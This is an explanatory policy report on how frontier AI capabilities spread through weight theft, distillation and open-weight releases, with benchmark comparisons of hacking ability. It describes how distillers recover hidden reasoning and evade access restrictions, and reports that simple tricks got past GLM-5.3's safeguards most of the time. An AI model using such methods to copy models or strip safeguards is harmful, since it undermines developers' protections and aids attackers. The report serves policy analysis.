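Even if Chinese models caught up with American ones, China would still have the chip shortage that Delaney mentions. The United States has 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China has 10 per cent, so if both devoted the same share of their chips to equally demanding models, the United States could run about seven copies for every Chinese one. That advantage could matter more than the 93-day gap in a contest to search the most software for flaws or run the most automated researchers.

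## Who can copy a leading model by theft or distillation?

A company or government that can't match a rival's training run can steal the finished weights, or it can collect the model's answers and train its own model on them, which is called distillation. Theft yields the whole model but requires defeating the developer's security, while distillation copies only some of the model's abilities but can be done through the same service the developer sells to everybody else.

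### What it takes to steal the weights

Much of the discussion of theft uses a scheme that Sella Nevo and colleagues devised for RAND in 2024, after interviewing about thirty experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. They defined a security level for each of the five grades on RAND's scale of attackers, which should stop attackers of that grade. The last column of the table shows roughly where the five classes of actor fit on this scale.

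| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Class of actor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Individuals |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Individuals and most criminal groups |
| 3 | Leading criminal hackers, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | The strongest small groups; companies willing to break the law |
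| 4 | Most routine operations by the leading cyber powers, which can each run over 100 a year | Great powers and the more capable of the other states |
| 5 | The handful of operations that the strongest states care about most | Great powers, and perhaps one or two other states |

Level two is mostly ordinary good practice, such as frequent software updates and guarded data centres. It does not cover dishonest employees, whom the experts considered a serious danger. At level three, a developer also cuts the number of people who can reach the weights and keeps two independent layers of defence around them. Level four calls for four layers and hardware that limits how fast data can leave. This limit should help because the weights of a frontier model fill terabytes. Level five calls for eight layers and keeping the weights on machines with no outside connection, except where the model is serving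 customers.

Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach security level five, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* came out in 2026, so engineers are still working out what a data centre at that level must have.

The experts largely agreed about what amateurs and criminals could do, but they disagreed about states. Some thought that level-three measures would stop any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The scheme is therefore more useful as a guide to protecting weights from criminals than from a state such as China.

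Developers set themselves similar limits. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than a hundred security controls, including limits on the flow of data out of its systems. It designed them to stop criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but not a state that singled out the company. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended RAND's level two for models with certain dangerous skills, and higher levels for models that could automate AI research. These are aims, and outsiders can't easily check whether the companies have met them. The aims fit Hendrycks's advice to put protection against terrorists ahead of protection against superpowers.

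Some weights have leaked without any sophisticated attack. RAND counts at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two: Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Meta had sent LLaMA to outside researchers and Mistral had given its model to a customer, so somebody with permission to use the weights could pass them on. Thefts by states would be much harder to spot. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public, so the shortage of known cases is poor evidence that states have not stolen weights.

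A thief can also take the methods behind a model. In 2024, American prosecutors indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider such methods harder to guard than weights. The methods help a great power or a large company train its next model, but are nearly useless to a gang that doesn't train models.

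### How distillation works

A distiller sends the teacher model many questions, saves the answers and trains the student model to predict them. If x is a question and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the teacher's answer, training reduces this quantity:

loss = −Σ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here q is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the question and the answer so far. The loss would be zero if the student assigned a probability of 1 to each of the teacher's tokens.

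A student that sees only the teacher's final answer, such as "42", may memorise it without learning the method. The teacher's step-by-step working is much more useful, so developers try to hide it and distillers try to recover it. A distiller can also use the teacher to grade answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude do this with a marking scheme, which would let DeepSeek reward its own model for good answers.

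Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can greatly improve a student model's coding, logical reasoning and use of software tools, with fewer exchanges than Chinese laboratories had collected. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds that the student can gain dangerous biological or hacking skills even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. The student does not inherit the teacher model's safeguards. Independent tests would be more convincing, because Anthropic wants governments to act against distillation and so has a motive to stress how well it works.

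Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) argues that a student model can approach its teacher on specific tasks, but can't acquire the design of the teacher's network or its methods for running efficiently. Chinese companies have invented important efficiency methods themselves. The paper also points out that frontier models now improve largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives scores. This limits what a student can learn from a teacher's answers alone, although the teacher can also write the tasks and score the student's attempts.

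Collecting the answers is cheap. The table shows what it might have cost, based on Anthropic's counts of exchanges with Claude and the illustrative assumptions of 2,000 tokens per exchange and $20 per million tokens.

| Company | Exchanges | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | $6,000 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | $140,000 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | $520,000 |
| Alibaba (May to July 2026) | over 151 million | $6 million |

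Even Alibaba's total would come to about 300 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of the text that Meituan used to train LongCat. By the rule of thumb that Cunningham used, training a student model of LongCat's size on those tokens once would take about 9 × 10²² operations, also less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train LongCat.

The expensive parts of distillation are building a capable student model and then training it further through practice. Distillation therefore favours large companies that already train their own models, and Anthropic argues that limits on chips restrict it too. A small firm can avoid most of the expense by starting from published weights. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley did this in 2023 when they made Alpaca and Vicuna by training versions of Meta's LLaMA on material from OpenAI's models. A criminal group could do the same for a narrow skill, but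 downloading a finished model would usually be easier.

Distillers also need access to a model's outputs. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or its successor Mythos 5, neither of which it offers to the general public. A developer can therefore prevent most distillation by keeping a model private, but it gives up most of its customers, and thieves can still try to steal the weights.

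### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. By September, Anthropic had disrupted further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. Alibaba's was the largest it had measured, with nearly 3 million exchanges on the busiest day. Anthropic says Alibaba used the exchanges to train three versions of its Qwen model.

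The American government took the companies' side. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) describes a joint warning from the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the country's cyber security agency. The agencies named the same four companies, along with StepFun and Z.ai, and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, they called distillation the "core" of the accused companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

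At the end of that month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reported an attempt, which began in early July, to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

None of the three accused companies had responded publicly to Anthropic's February claims when TechInformed covered them. TechRadar reports that the Chinese Embassy in Washington denied similar accusations and said that China takes intellectual property seriously.

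In July, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

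Xian's dates make it very unlikely that Fable was K3's main teacher. But a company can add a new teacher's answers late in training. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Moonshot could also have been learning from older Claude models for months, as Anthropic alleged in February.

Other critics dispute that distillation is theft. According to Shen, several AI experts said on social media that nobody holds copyright in a model's output, and Fudan University finds no clear legal precedent. The university also accuses the Americans of double standards, because Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books and the American company Anysphere built a coding model on Kimi K2.5. The second example is weak because Moonshot had published K2.5's weights for others to build on, whereas Anthropic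 does not sell access to Claude in China.

Anthropic's evidence about who was responsible includes IP addresses, account records and, in some cases, observations by other companies. Anthropic traced some accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence, but several American companies and agencies have reached similar conclusions, so Chinese laboratories probably did carry out large-scale distillation.

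How much distillation helped the accused companies is much less certain. The best test would be to train the same student model twice, once with the exchanges and once without, which only those companies can do. The claim that distillation is the core of their strategy therefore goes further than the published evidence. If the claim is right, the companies are also vulnerable, because American developers are getting better at blocking distillation. Kratsios has argued that distilled abilities may not hold up over time for this reason, according to Axios.

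### Kimi K3's uneven skills

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did much worse on the flaws in Chrome than expected from its general ability. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced hacking, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few examples of it. The government testers had switched off such filters on the American models, so they were measuring skills that a distiller could hardly have copied.

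This is plausible but in some tension with Anthropic's finding that dangerous skills can carry over from exchanges about other subjects. Both could be true if general reasoning is enough for moderately difficult hacking but the hardest exploits need practice on similar problems. A simpler explanation is that Moonshot, which is short of chips, may have concentrated on the coding and office work that customers pay for. If The Decoder is right, K3 should also be weak in other areas where Claude refuses to help, such as the most dangerous parts of biology.

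### Where a copy goes next

A state that steals weights has good reasons to keep the theft secret and not share the weights. If the developer finds out, it will improve its security, and the state may be unable to steal the next model. If the state shares the weights, its rivals gain the same abilities. A theft by China might therefore not give criminals, or even most Chinese companies, access to the model.

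But states sometimes fail to keep their secrets. In 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools obtained from the NSA. Within weeks, hackers whom the American government later linked to North Korea used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which RAND says infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. The weights of a large model would spread less easily than these tools, because running them requires expensive servers. But a copied model would be harder to counter. Microsoft had already released an update that protected computers against WannaCry, and no update can disable a copied model.

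Criminals have less reason for secrecy, since they can sell the same file to several buyers or demand a ransom for it. Anthropic describes hackers linked to the ShinyHunters group who stole over a terabyte of data from a technology company and posted it on a public website to pressure the victim into paying. A gang that published stolen model weights this way could supply every other class of actor at once. If it sold them privately, buyers would need enough computing power to run the model, which would rule out many small groups.

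Publishing stolen weights would be risky for a large company, because the original developer could compare them with its own and probably prove the theft, even if the company had trained them somewhat further. A distilled model has its own weights, so the evidence of copying is much weaker, and a company can publish the model, deny the copying and win customers around the world.

Researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had distilled its GLM-5.2 model from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, though nobody has proved this and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that users of Russian-language hacking forums were soon discussing how easily they could get round GLM-5.2's safeguards. If Graphistry is right, those hackers got some of the abilities of two closed American models without having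 to steal or distill them themselves.

Small groups can also supply large companies. According to Anthropic, the Chinese laboratories often reach Claude through resellers that open accounts with false identities and stolen credit cards. Some resellers also save their customers' exchanges with the model and sell them as training data. A laboratory can therefore buy material for distillation without querying Claude itself, and banning its own accounts will not prevent this.

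The supply can also fail if a company sells access to its distilled model but keeps the weights private. Criminals would then need an account that the company could close, as they do with the American original.

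## Do small firms and small groups depend on what large developers release?

None of the strongest open-weight models of 2026 came from a small firm. Moonshot made Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, Z.ai made GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, DeepSeek made V4-Pro, and Amazon made Ergo. Everyone else who runs these models got them, directly or indirectly, from one of these four companies.

Z.ai is the closest to an exception. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in 2019, and its revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing body. Anthropic spent about that much on computing every day in the third quarter of 2026. But Z.ai did not depend on its revenue alone. It went public in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion, and by mid-July its market value was $65 billion. A company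 that can raise money on that scale counts as large for the purpose of training models, even if its revenue is small.

Criminal and terrorist groups are much further from training such models. Cunningham estimates that the largest stage of Kimi K3's training took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ computing operations. That would cost $60 million at the 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar that Epoch AI assumed for 2023. Cheaper chips may have halved the cost since then, but it would still be about thirty times what the best-funded of these groups can spend on one operation, according to RAND's scale.

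### What a small firm can do itself

A small firm can do a lot once it has somebody else's weights. The cheapest way to adapt a model is to leave the original weights alone and train a small correction to them. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. If W is one of these matrices, the firm replaces it with

W + BA

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. Suppose W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, which makes 64 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the firm trains only 256,000 numbers, or 0.4 per cent as many. That can be enough to teach a model the vocabulary of a trade or the layout of a company's records.

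Heavier retraining can add much more. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai made GLM-5.3 entirely by training GLM-5.2 further. The company set up simulated workspaces where the model attempted long programming jobs, such as diagnosing and fixing slow software, and rewarded good attempts. It needed more workspaces than its engineers could build, so AI agents built some. Another agent marked the attempts, and its verdict counted only if it also accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one.

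In Z.ai's own tests, this training raised the model's score from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, the test with 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. Z.ai wanted a model that was good at finding flaws and had not planned for such a large gain in exploiting them.

Other companies could have started from the same model, because Z.ai had published GLM-5.2's weights in June. Retraining all 753 billion weights with standard methods takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 12 terabytes in total, which would fill about 85 of Nvidia's H200 chips. At an assumed $4 an hour per chip, they would cost about $250,000 a month. A small firm with investors could pay that, though Z.ai probably used many more chips for the practice attempts. The firm would also need engineers who could design good tasks and find out which ones worked. It could perhaps do this for one speciality, such as checking insurance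 claims, but would struggle to match Z.ai's gains in general programming.

Small firms can also reproduce older results cheaply from published methods, as Mosaic did with GPT-3. But no small firm could have trained a base model as good as GLM-5.2 in 2026, so small firms would have had nothing of that quality to adapt if no large company had published one.

Published weights protect a small firm from losing access to a model and let it do work that closed models refuse. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Hugging Face, the company whose website hosts most published models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after leading American models declined to help.

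### How many months behind?

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* is the most detailed public measurement of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. It gives results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro as of July 2026.

The institute first gave the models 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. Eighteen tasks needed a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest eight would normally require a specialist with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

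The second test, "The Last Ones", was a 32-step attack on the simulated company network that Kimi K3 later broke through. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at hacking.

AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months. In its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

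The institute lists several limits. It did not tune its set-up to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimates them slightly. It regards the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. Nobody was defending the network, and models faced no penalty for setting off an alarm.

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is consistent with the lower end of this range. CAISI rated the model equal to Opus 4.6 at hacking, but in overall ability equal only to GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

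Epoch AI repeated the comparison in October, after GLM-5.3 came out. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used an index that combines several hacking tests. Mantell and Stewart report that GLM-5.3 scored 160, which put it between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

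| Tester | Open-weight model | What the test covered | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, July | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 narrow hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | 32-step network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | nearly 7 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking overall | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
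| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI reported a longer lag than AISI largely because it counted from a different date. AISI compared release dates, whereas Epoch AI counted back from October, several weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August. GPT-5.5 was between four and five months old when the weights came out, so by AISI's method the lag had hardly changed.

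All these measurements also predate Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November. It leads open-weight models in general ability and may have narrowed the gap in hacking too.

### Why the lag depends on the task

The testers disagree on whether open models are further behind at hacking than at other tasks. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier at hacking than at other tasks. Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of four months in general ability in the first part of 2026, which is shorter than its later figure for hacking.

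Part of the explanation is that some tests are now too easy to show the difference between the models. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent on a set of advanced school mathematics problems and Claude Mythos Preview scored 99.5. But on a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent and Mythos Preview 80.1. The private test may also be fairer, since no developer could have trained its model on the answers.

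A model can be good at each kind of attack and still fail at a long task because it loses track of its plan after a dozen steps. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck in the simulated network for this reason or because it was weak at some kind of attack.

Kimi K3's results were similarly uneven. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives it 32 per cent on ExploitBench, and The Decoder puts the average for the leading American models at 76.2 per cent. In the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models.

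K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. This difference matters less than the averages suggest if an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a one in ten chance, an attacker who tries twenty times has a nearly 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Against a real company, though, failed attempts might well alert someone before one succeeds.

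What a developer trains for also matters, and can very quickly change what released models can do. In July, Kimi K3 did not run code of the attacker's choice on any of the 41 Chrome flaws. GLM-5.3 did so on seven of them in tests that Japan's AI Safety Institute published at the end of October, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In early October, the institute had reported that advanced exploit-writing had spread to open models only to a limited extent. This fairly described GLM-5.2, but GLM-5.3's weights had already been public for a month.

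The Japanese testers also nearly missed the change. In their first run, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, well below its predecessor. They read the logs and found that on 32 of the 41 tasks the model had never called the tool that marks its work. After they changed three settings, mostly to do with whether the model could see its earlier reasoning, its average rose to 8.34 points, compared with 5.22 for Claude Opus 4.8. The institute warns that failing to find an ability under one set of conditions does not prove that a model lacks it, especially since attackers can change an open model however they like.

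A score of 8.34 out of 16 is 52 per cent, compared with the 57 per cent CAISI measured for Mythos Preview on the same test in July. So by the end of August, a model available for download nearly matched Mythos Preview on this test of the ability that had led Anthropic to keep it off the market in April. The test is limited because it runs V8 without the other defences of a real browser, and because the V8 flaws it uses are publicly known, so a model may have seen solutions during training.

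### Months instead of years

Falling training costs alone would have meant a much longer wait. In the earlier example, the group with $1 million waits over six years at the threefold rate, and about 20 months even at the sixtyfold rate. Published weights cut the wait to four to seven months, and the group did not need to know how to train a model.

Different policies also affect the two delays. A government could lengthen the six years by restricting chips or slowing research into better methods. Neither would do much to lengthen the wait for a criminal who depends on Z.ai's next release.

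### The cost of running a large model

Having the weights is only useful to someone who can run them. The memory a model needs is roughly

memory in bytes ≈ N × b / 8

where N is the number of weights and b is the number of bits used to store each one. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, so at 16 bits each it needs about 1,500 gigabytes. Users can shrink a model by storing each weight less precisely, which makes it somewhat worse. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) lists versions from 1,508 gigabytes down to 217, the smallest of which loses a good deal of quality. A medium version of 467 gigabytes just fits into an Apple desktop computer that costs a little over €10,000.

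Such a computer would be slow. At 20 tokens a second, it would take almost 14 hours to write a million tokens, and a long attack can use many millions. A server with eight H200 chips would be much faster and could hold the 801-gigabyte version. At $4 an hour for each chip, the lone professional on RAND's scale, with $10,000 to spend, could rent that server for about 13 days. Kimi K3 has almost four times as many weights and would need several such servers.

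Most users will find it cheaper to pay a company that already runs the model. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one full attempt at the simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, and $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. AISI did not buy the open models from their developers, so its real costs may have differed. The Japanese institute put the cost of running GLM-5.3 on all 41 Chrome flaws at $679. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026), GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on Firefox for roughly $1,000 each.

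KIberblick argues that publishing GLM-5.3 helps attackers less than people think, because anyone who can afford the hardware could also have afforded $20 for access to a commercial model. This is true of the money, but a commercial developer can refuse a request or close an account, and nobody can do that to a criminal who runs the model himself. The Japanese institute also mentions reports of attackers who avoid paying for hardware by running open-weight models on hijacked cloud servers.

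So for a criminal group of ten people, the hardware is an expense and not much of a barrier. It matters more to an individual with a gaming computer. A gaming chip with 32 gigabytes of memory can hold a model of roughly 50 billion weights at four bits each, with some room to work in. GLM-5.3 is about fifteen times that size. If better methods reduced the number of weights needed for a given ability threefold every year, it would take

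ln 15 / ln 3 ≈ 2.5 years

for GLM-5.3's abilities to fit. The threefold rate is an assumption, borrowed from the gains that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to better methods, but the result is close to Toner's "couple of years".

Smaller models are already useful for less demanding work. Z.ai has published a version of GLM-5.3 with 320 billion weights, which is still too large for a gaming chip. In a discussion of *How far behind are open models*, one programmer with access to Opus 4.6 said they sometimes preferred an open model with 27 billion weights, because it handles the boring work but they still have to understand the code.

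### The release decisions of 2026

A few decisions by large companies determined when small actors got these models. First, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Selected defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published.

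By late June, GLM-5.2 was available, but open models had not closed the gap with Mythos Preview. In CAISI's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent and Mythos Preview scored 57, so defenders who had Mythos were still well ahead of anyone who relied on downloaded models. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, was therefore premature in thinking that the gap had closed.

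When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it held back the weights for two weeks because the model had turned out to be so good at hacking. At first, only selected security partners could use it, in controlled settings. The company also added filters and trained the model to refuse malicious requests. But it argued that small security teams and free-software developers should have strong tools too, not just a few closed-model companies, Baptista and Chen report. Z.ai admitted that it could not control what people did with the weights once they were released.

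The weights came out on 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Two weeks adds little to that gap, and KIberblick notes that outsiders can't judge what Z.ai achieved with the extra time. Fasano and colleagues found that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. Anthropic has an interest in this result, because it competes with Z.ai and favours restricted access. But the exact percentage matters little for a downloaded model, because users who run a model themselves can remove its safeguards, as CAISI points out.

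On 16 October, the Chinese government then published its own draft export controls, which cover 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through a website or app. It exempts technology that is already public, so GLM-5.3 would be unaffected. Other open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing procedure. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

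The draft would probably make little difference to most releases, and the commerce ministry says most AI technology will remain free to export. But if the simplified procedure applies to new weights, officials could stop a particular model from being released publicly by refusing it a licence. The Chinese government could use this power to prevent misuse or to keep a good model for Chinese companies.

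A week later, Moonshot took a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing material about cyber attacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), but that was still far above the previous model's 33 per cent. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. GLM-5.3 shows how much hacking skill later training can add, so someone with enough chips and expertise might restore what Moonshot removed.

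### Does one publisher make the spread inevitable?

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called it "another step towards the inevitable proliferation of very strong cyber capabilities", in a post that traeai quotes, but at least the timing of that step depended on Z.ai's choice to release the weights. Z.ai could have kept them and sold access to the model, as Anthropic does with its models, and no small firm could have trained a substitute that month.

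The obvious reply is that Z.ai's restraint would have achieved little unless everyone else showed it too. Suppose that n companies can make a model with some dangerous ability, and that each publishes it with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one publishes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If six companies decide independently and each has a 30 per cent chance of publishing, the chance that at least one publishes is 88 per cent. If all six became half as likely to publish, it would still be 62 per cent. One company changing its mind hardly affects the result. The number of companies is also growing. CAISI had already noted in its assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from November 2025, that more Chinese developers were reaching the open-weight frontier.

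This is a good argument against relying on voluntary restraint but a weaker one against rules, because the formula assumes that companies decide independently, and a law would change all their decisions at once. The companies behind the leading open models of 2026 are in China and the United States, so two governments could bind all of them. China's draft gives its government a possible way to do this. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration also seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models.

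If only one of the two countries stopped its companies from publishing, the other's could still publish, but small actors might have to wait longer. In Raschka's December comparison, the best American open-weight model was almost three months further behind than the best Chinese one, so if China alone had stopped its companies, the lag might have been about that much longer. Defenders could use those months, though many power and water companies would need far longer to replace their old systems.

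Both governments also have reasons to let their companies release open models, which win customers abroad and help small firms at home that can't afford to train their own. Without an agreement, each government may fear that a ban would give the other these advantages. Further spread is therefore likely, but it depends on decisions that a few dozen executives and officials have yet to make. The release of GLM-5.3 and other existing open models can't be undone, because anyone may have kept a copy.

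## Does a strong model let a small group do great harm?

Small groups can now download models that write working attacks on software. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, still think governments should worry less about who has such models and more about the other things an attacker needs. They argue more generally in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI is a powerful but ordinary technology, like electricity or the internet. They defended that view in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

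Kapoor and Narayanan's best-known argument, which is about jobs, is that a new model changes the economy slowly because companies have to build products around it, reorganise their work and deal with regulators. They don't claim that criminals will be equally slow, since an attacker can skip these steps. On misuse, they argue that a model is only one of several things an attacker needs, and that governments can make the others harder to get.

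A biological attack takes materials, specialised equipment and tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing a job and can't easily write down. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, keep track of who has dangerous materials, and pay trusted experts to use AI to look for gaps in these controls. These measures would help whether or not the attacker had a model.

For cyber attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan point to fuzzers, programs that feed software odd inputs until something breaks. For years, fuzzers have been far better than people at finding certain flaws, and anyone can download them. Defenders coped by running the same tools on their own systems, which they could examine more closely than any outsider. In the early years of the internet, though, fifteen-year-olds could still knock large shopping sites offline. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to put schools, hospitals, power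 grids and small government agencies at real risk.

For *Revolution or Evolution?*, a year-long study for the American Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Bajema and Zarka (2025) surveyed and interviewed specialists in weapons of mass destruction who advise governments. The specialists gave similar answers, and Bajema and Zarka concluded that AI had not yet revolutionised the spread of such weapons. They stress that a greater ability to build a weapon does not automatically lead anyone to build or use one. Intent remains decisive, and policy can influence it. A group that gets hold of a dangerous material must also deliver it and keep control of it. These are expert opinions from 2025, and there are few real cases to check them against.

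Kapoor and Narayanan also object to the burden of keeping models away from people. A government serious about this would have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. Companies and ordinary users would face these restrictions before anybody had done any harm. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restrictions might help for a few months and regard export controls on chips as a modest step. But they fear that a country relying on a single barrier will be unprepared if somebody finds a much cheaper way to train models. Toner wants governments to use the adaptation buffer for much the same reason.

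They admit that their plan's main weakness is its need for cooperation from lawmakers, agencies, hospitals and utilities, which the American government has been bad at organising. Supervising a few dozen AI companies may be less effective in the long run than securing thousands of hospitals and power companies, but it is a much smaller job.

### How much difference one input makes

Suppose that an attack requires knowledge, materials, practical skill and delivery, and that a group has a separate chance of managing each. If it must manage all four, and the chances are independent, its overall chance of success is

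P = k × m × s × d

where k stands for knowledge, m for materials, s for practical skill and d for delivery. The table starts from k = 0.1, m = 0.3, s = 0.2 and d = 0.3. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Situation | One group succeeds | At least one of 100 groups succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.18% | 16% |
| AI raises knowledge to 0.4 | 0.72% | 51% |
| AI also raises practical skill to 0.4 | 1.44% | 77% |
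| As above, but controls cut access to materials to 0.03 | 0.14% | 13% |

Almost every group fails in all four situations, as the fourth view predicts. But a fourfold gain in knowledge makes each group four times as likely to succeed, even if it is unlikely to get the other inputs, and a country with many enemies has to worry that one of them will succeed. The need for other inputs makes AI irrelevant only if one of those inputs is nearly impossible to get.

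The last row supports Kapoor and Narayanan, because it shows that controls on materials can more than offset the risk AI adds, without anyone restricting a model. Intent matters just as much. If only five groups wanted to carry out such an attack, the 77 per cent figure would fall to 7 per cent.

The usual reply to the fourth view is that AI can supply some of the missing inputs by coaching people through practical work, as in the third row. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult whose anthrax project failed, had money, members and intent but lacked know-how, and a good model might have detected its mistake.

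### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public experiment on whether AI can supply laboratory skill, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

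The participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that imitated the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Staff taught them safety and the basics of using a language model, but no biology. The judges did not know which group each sample came from.

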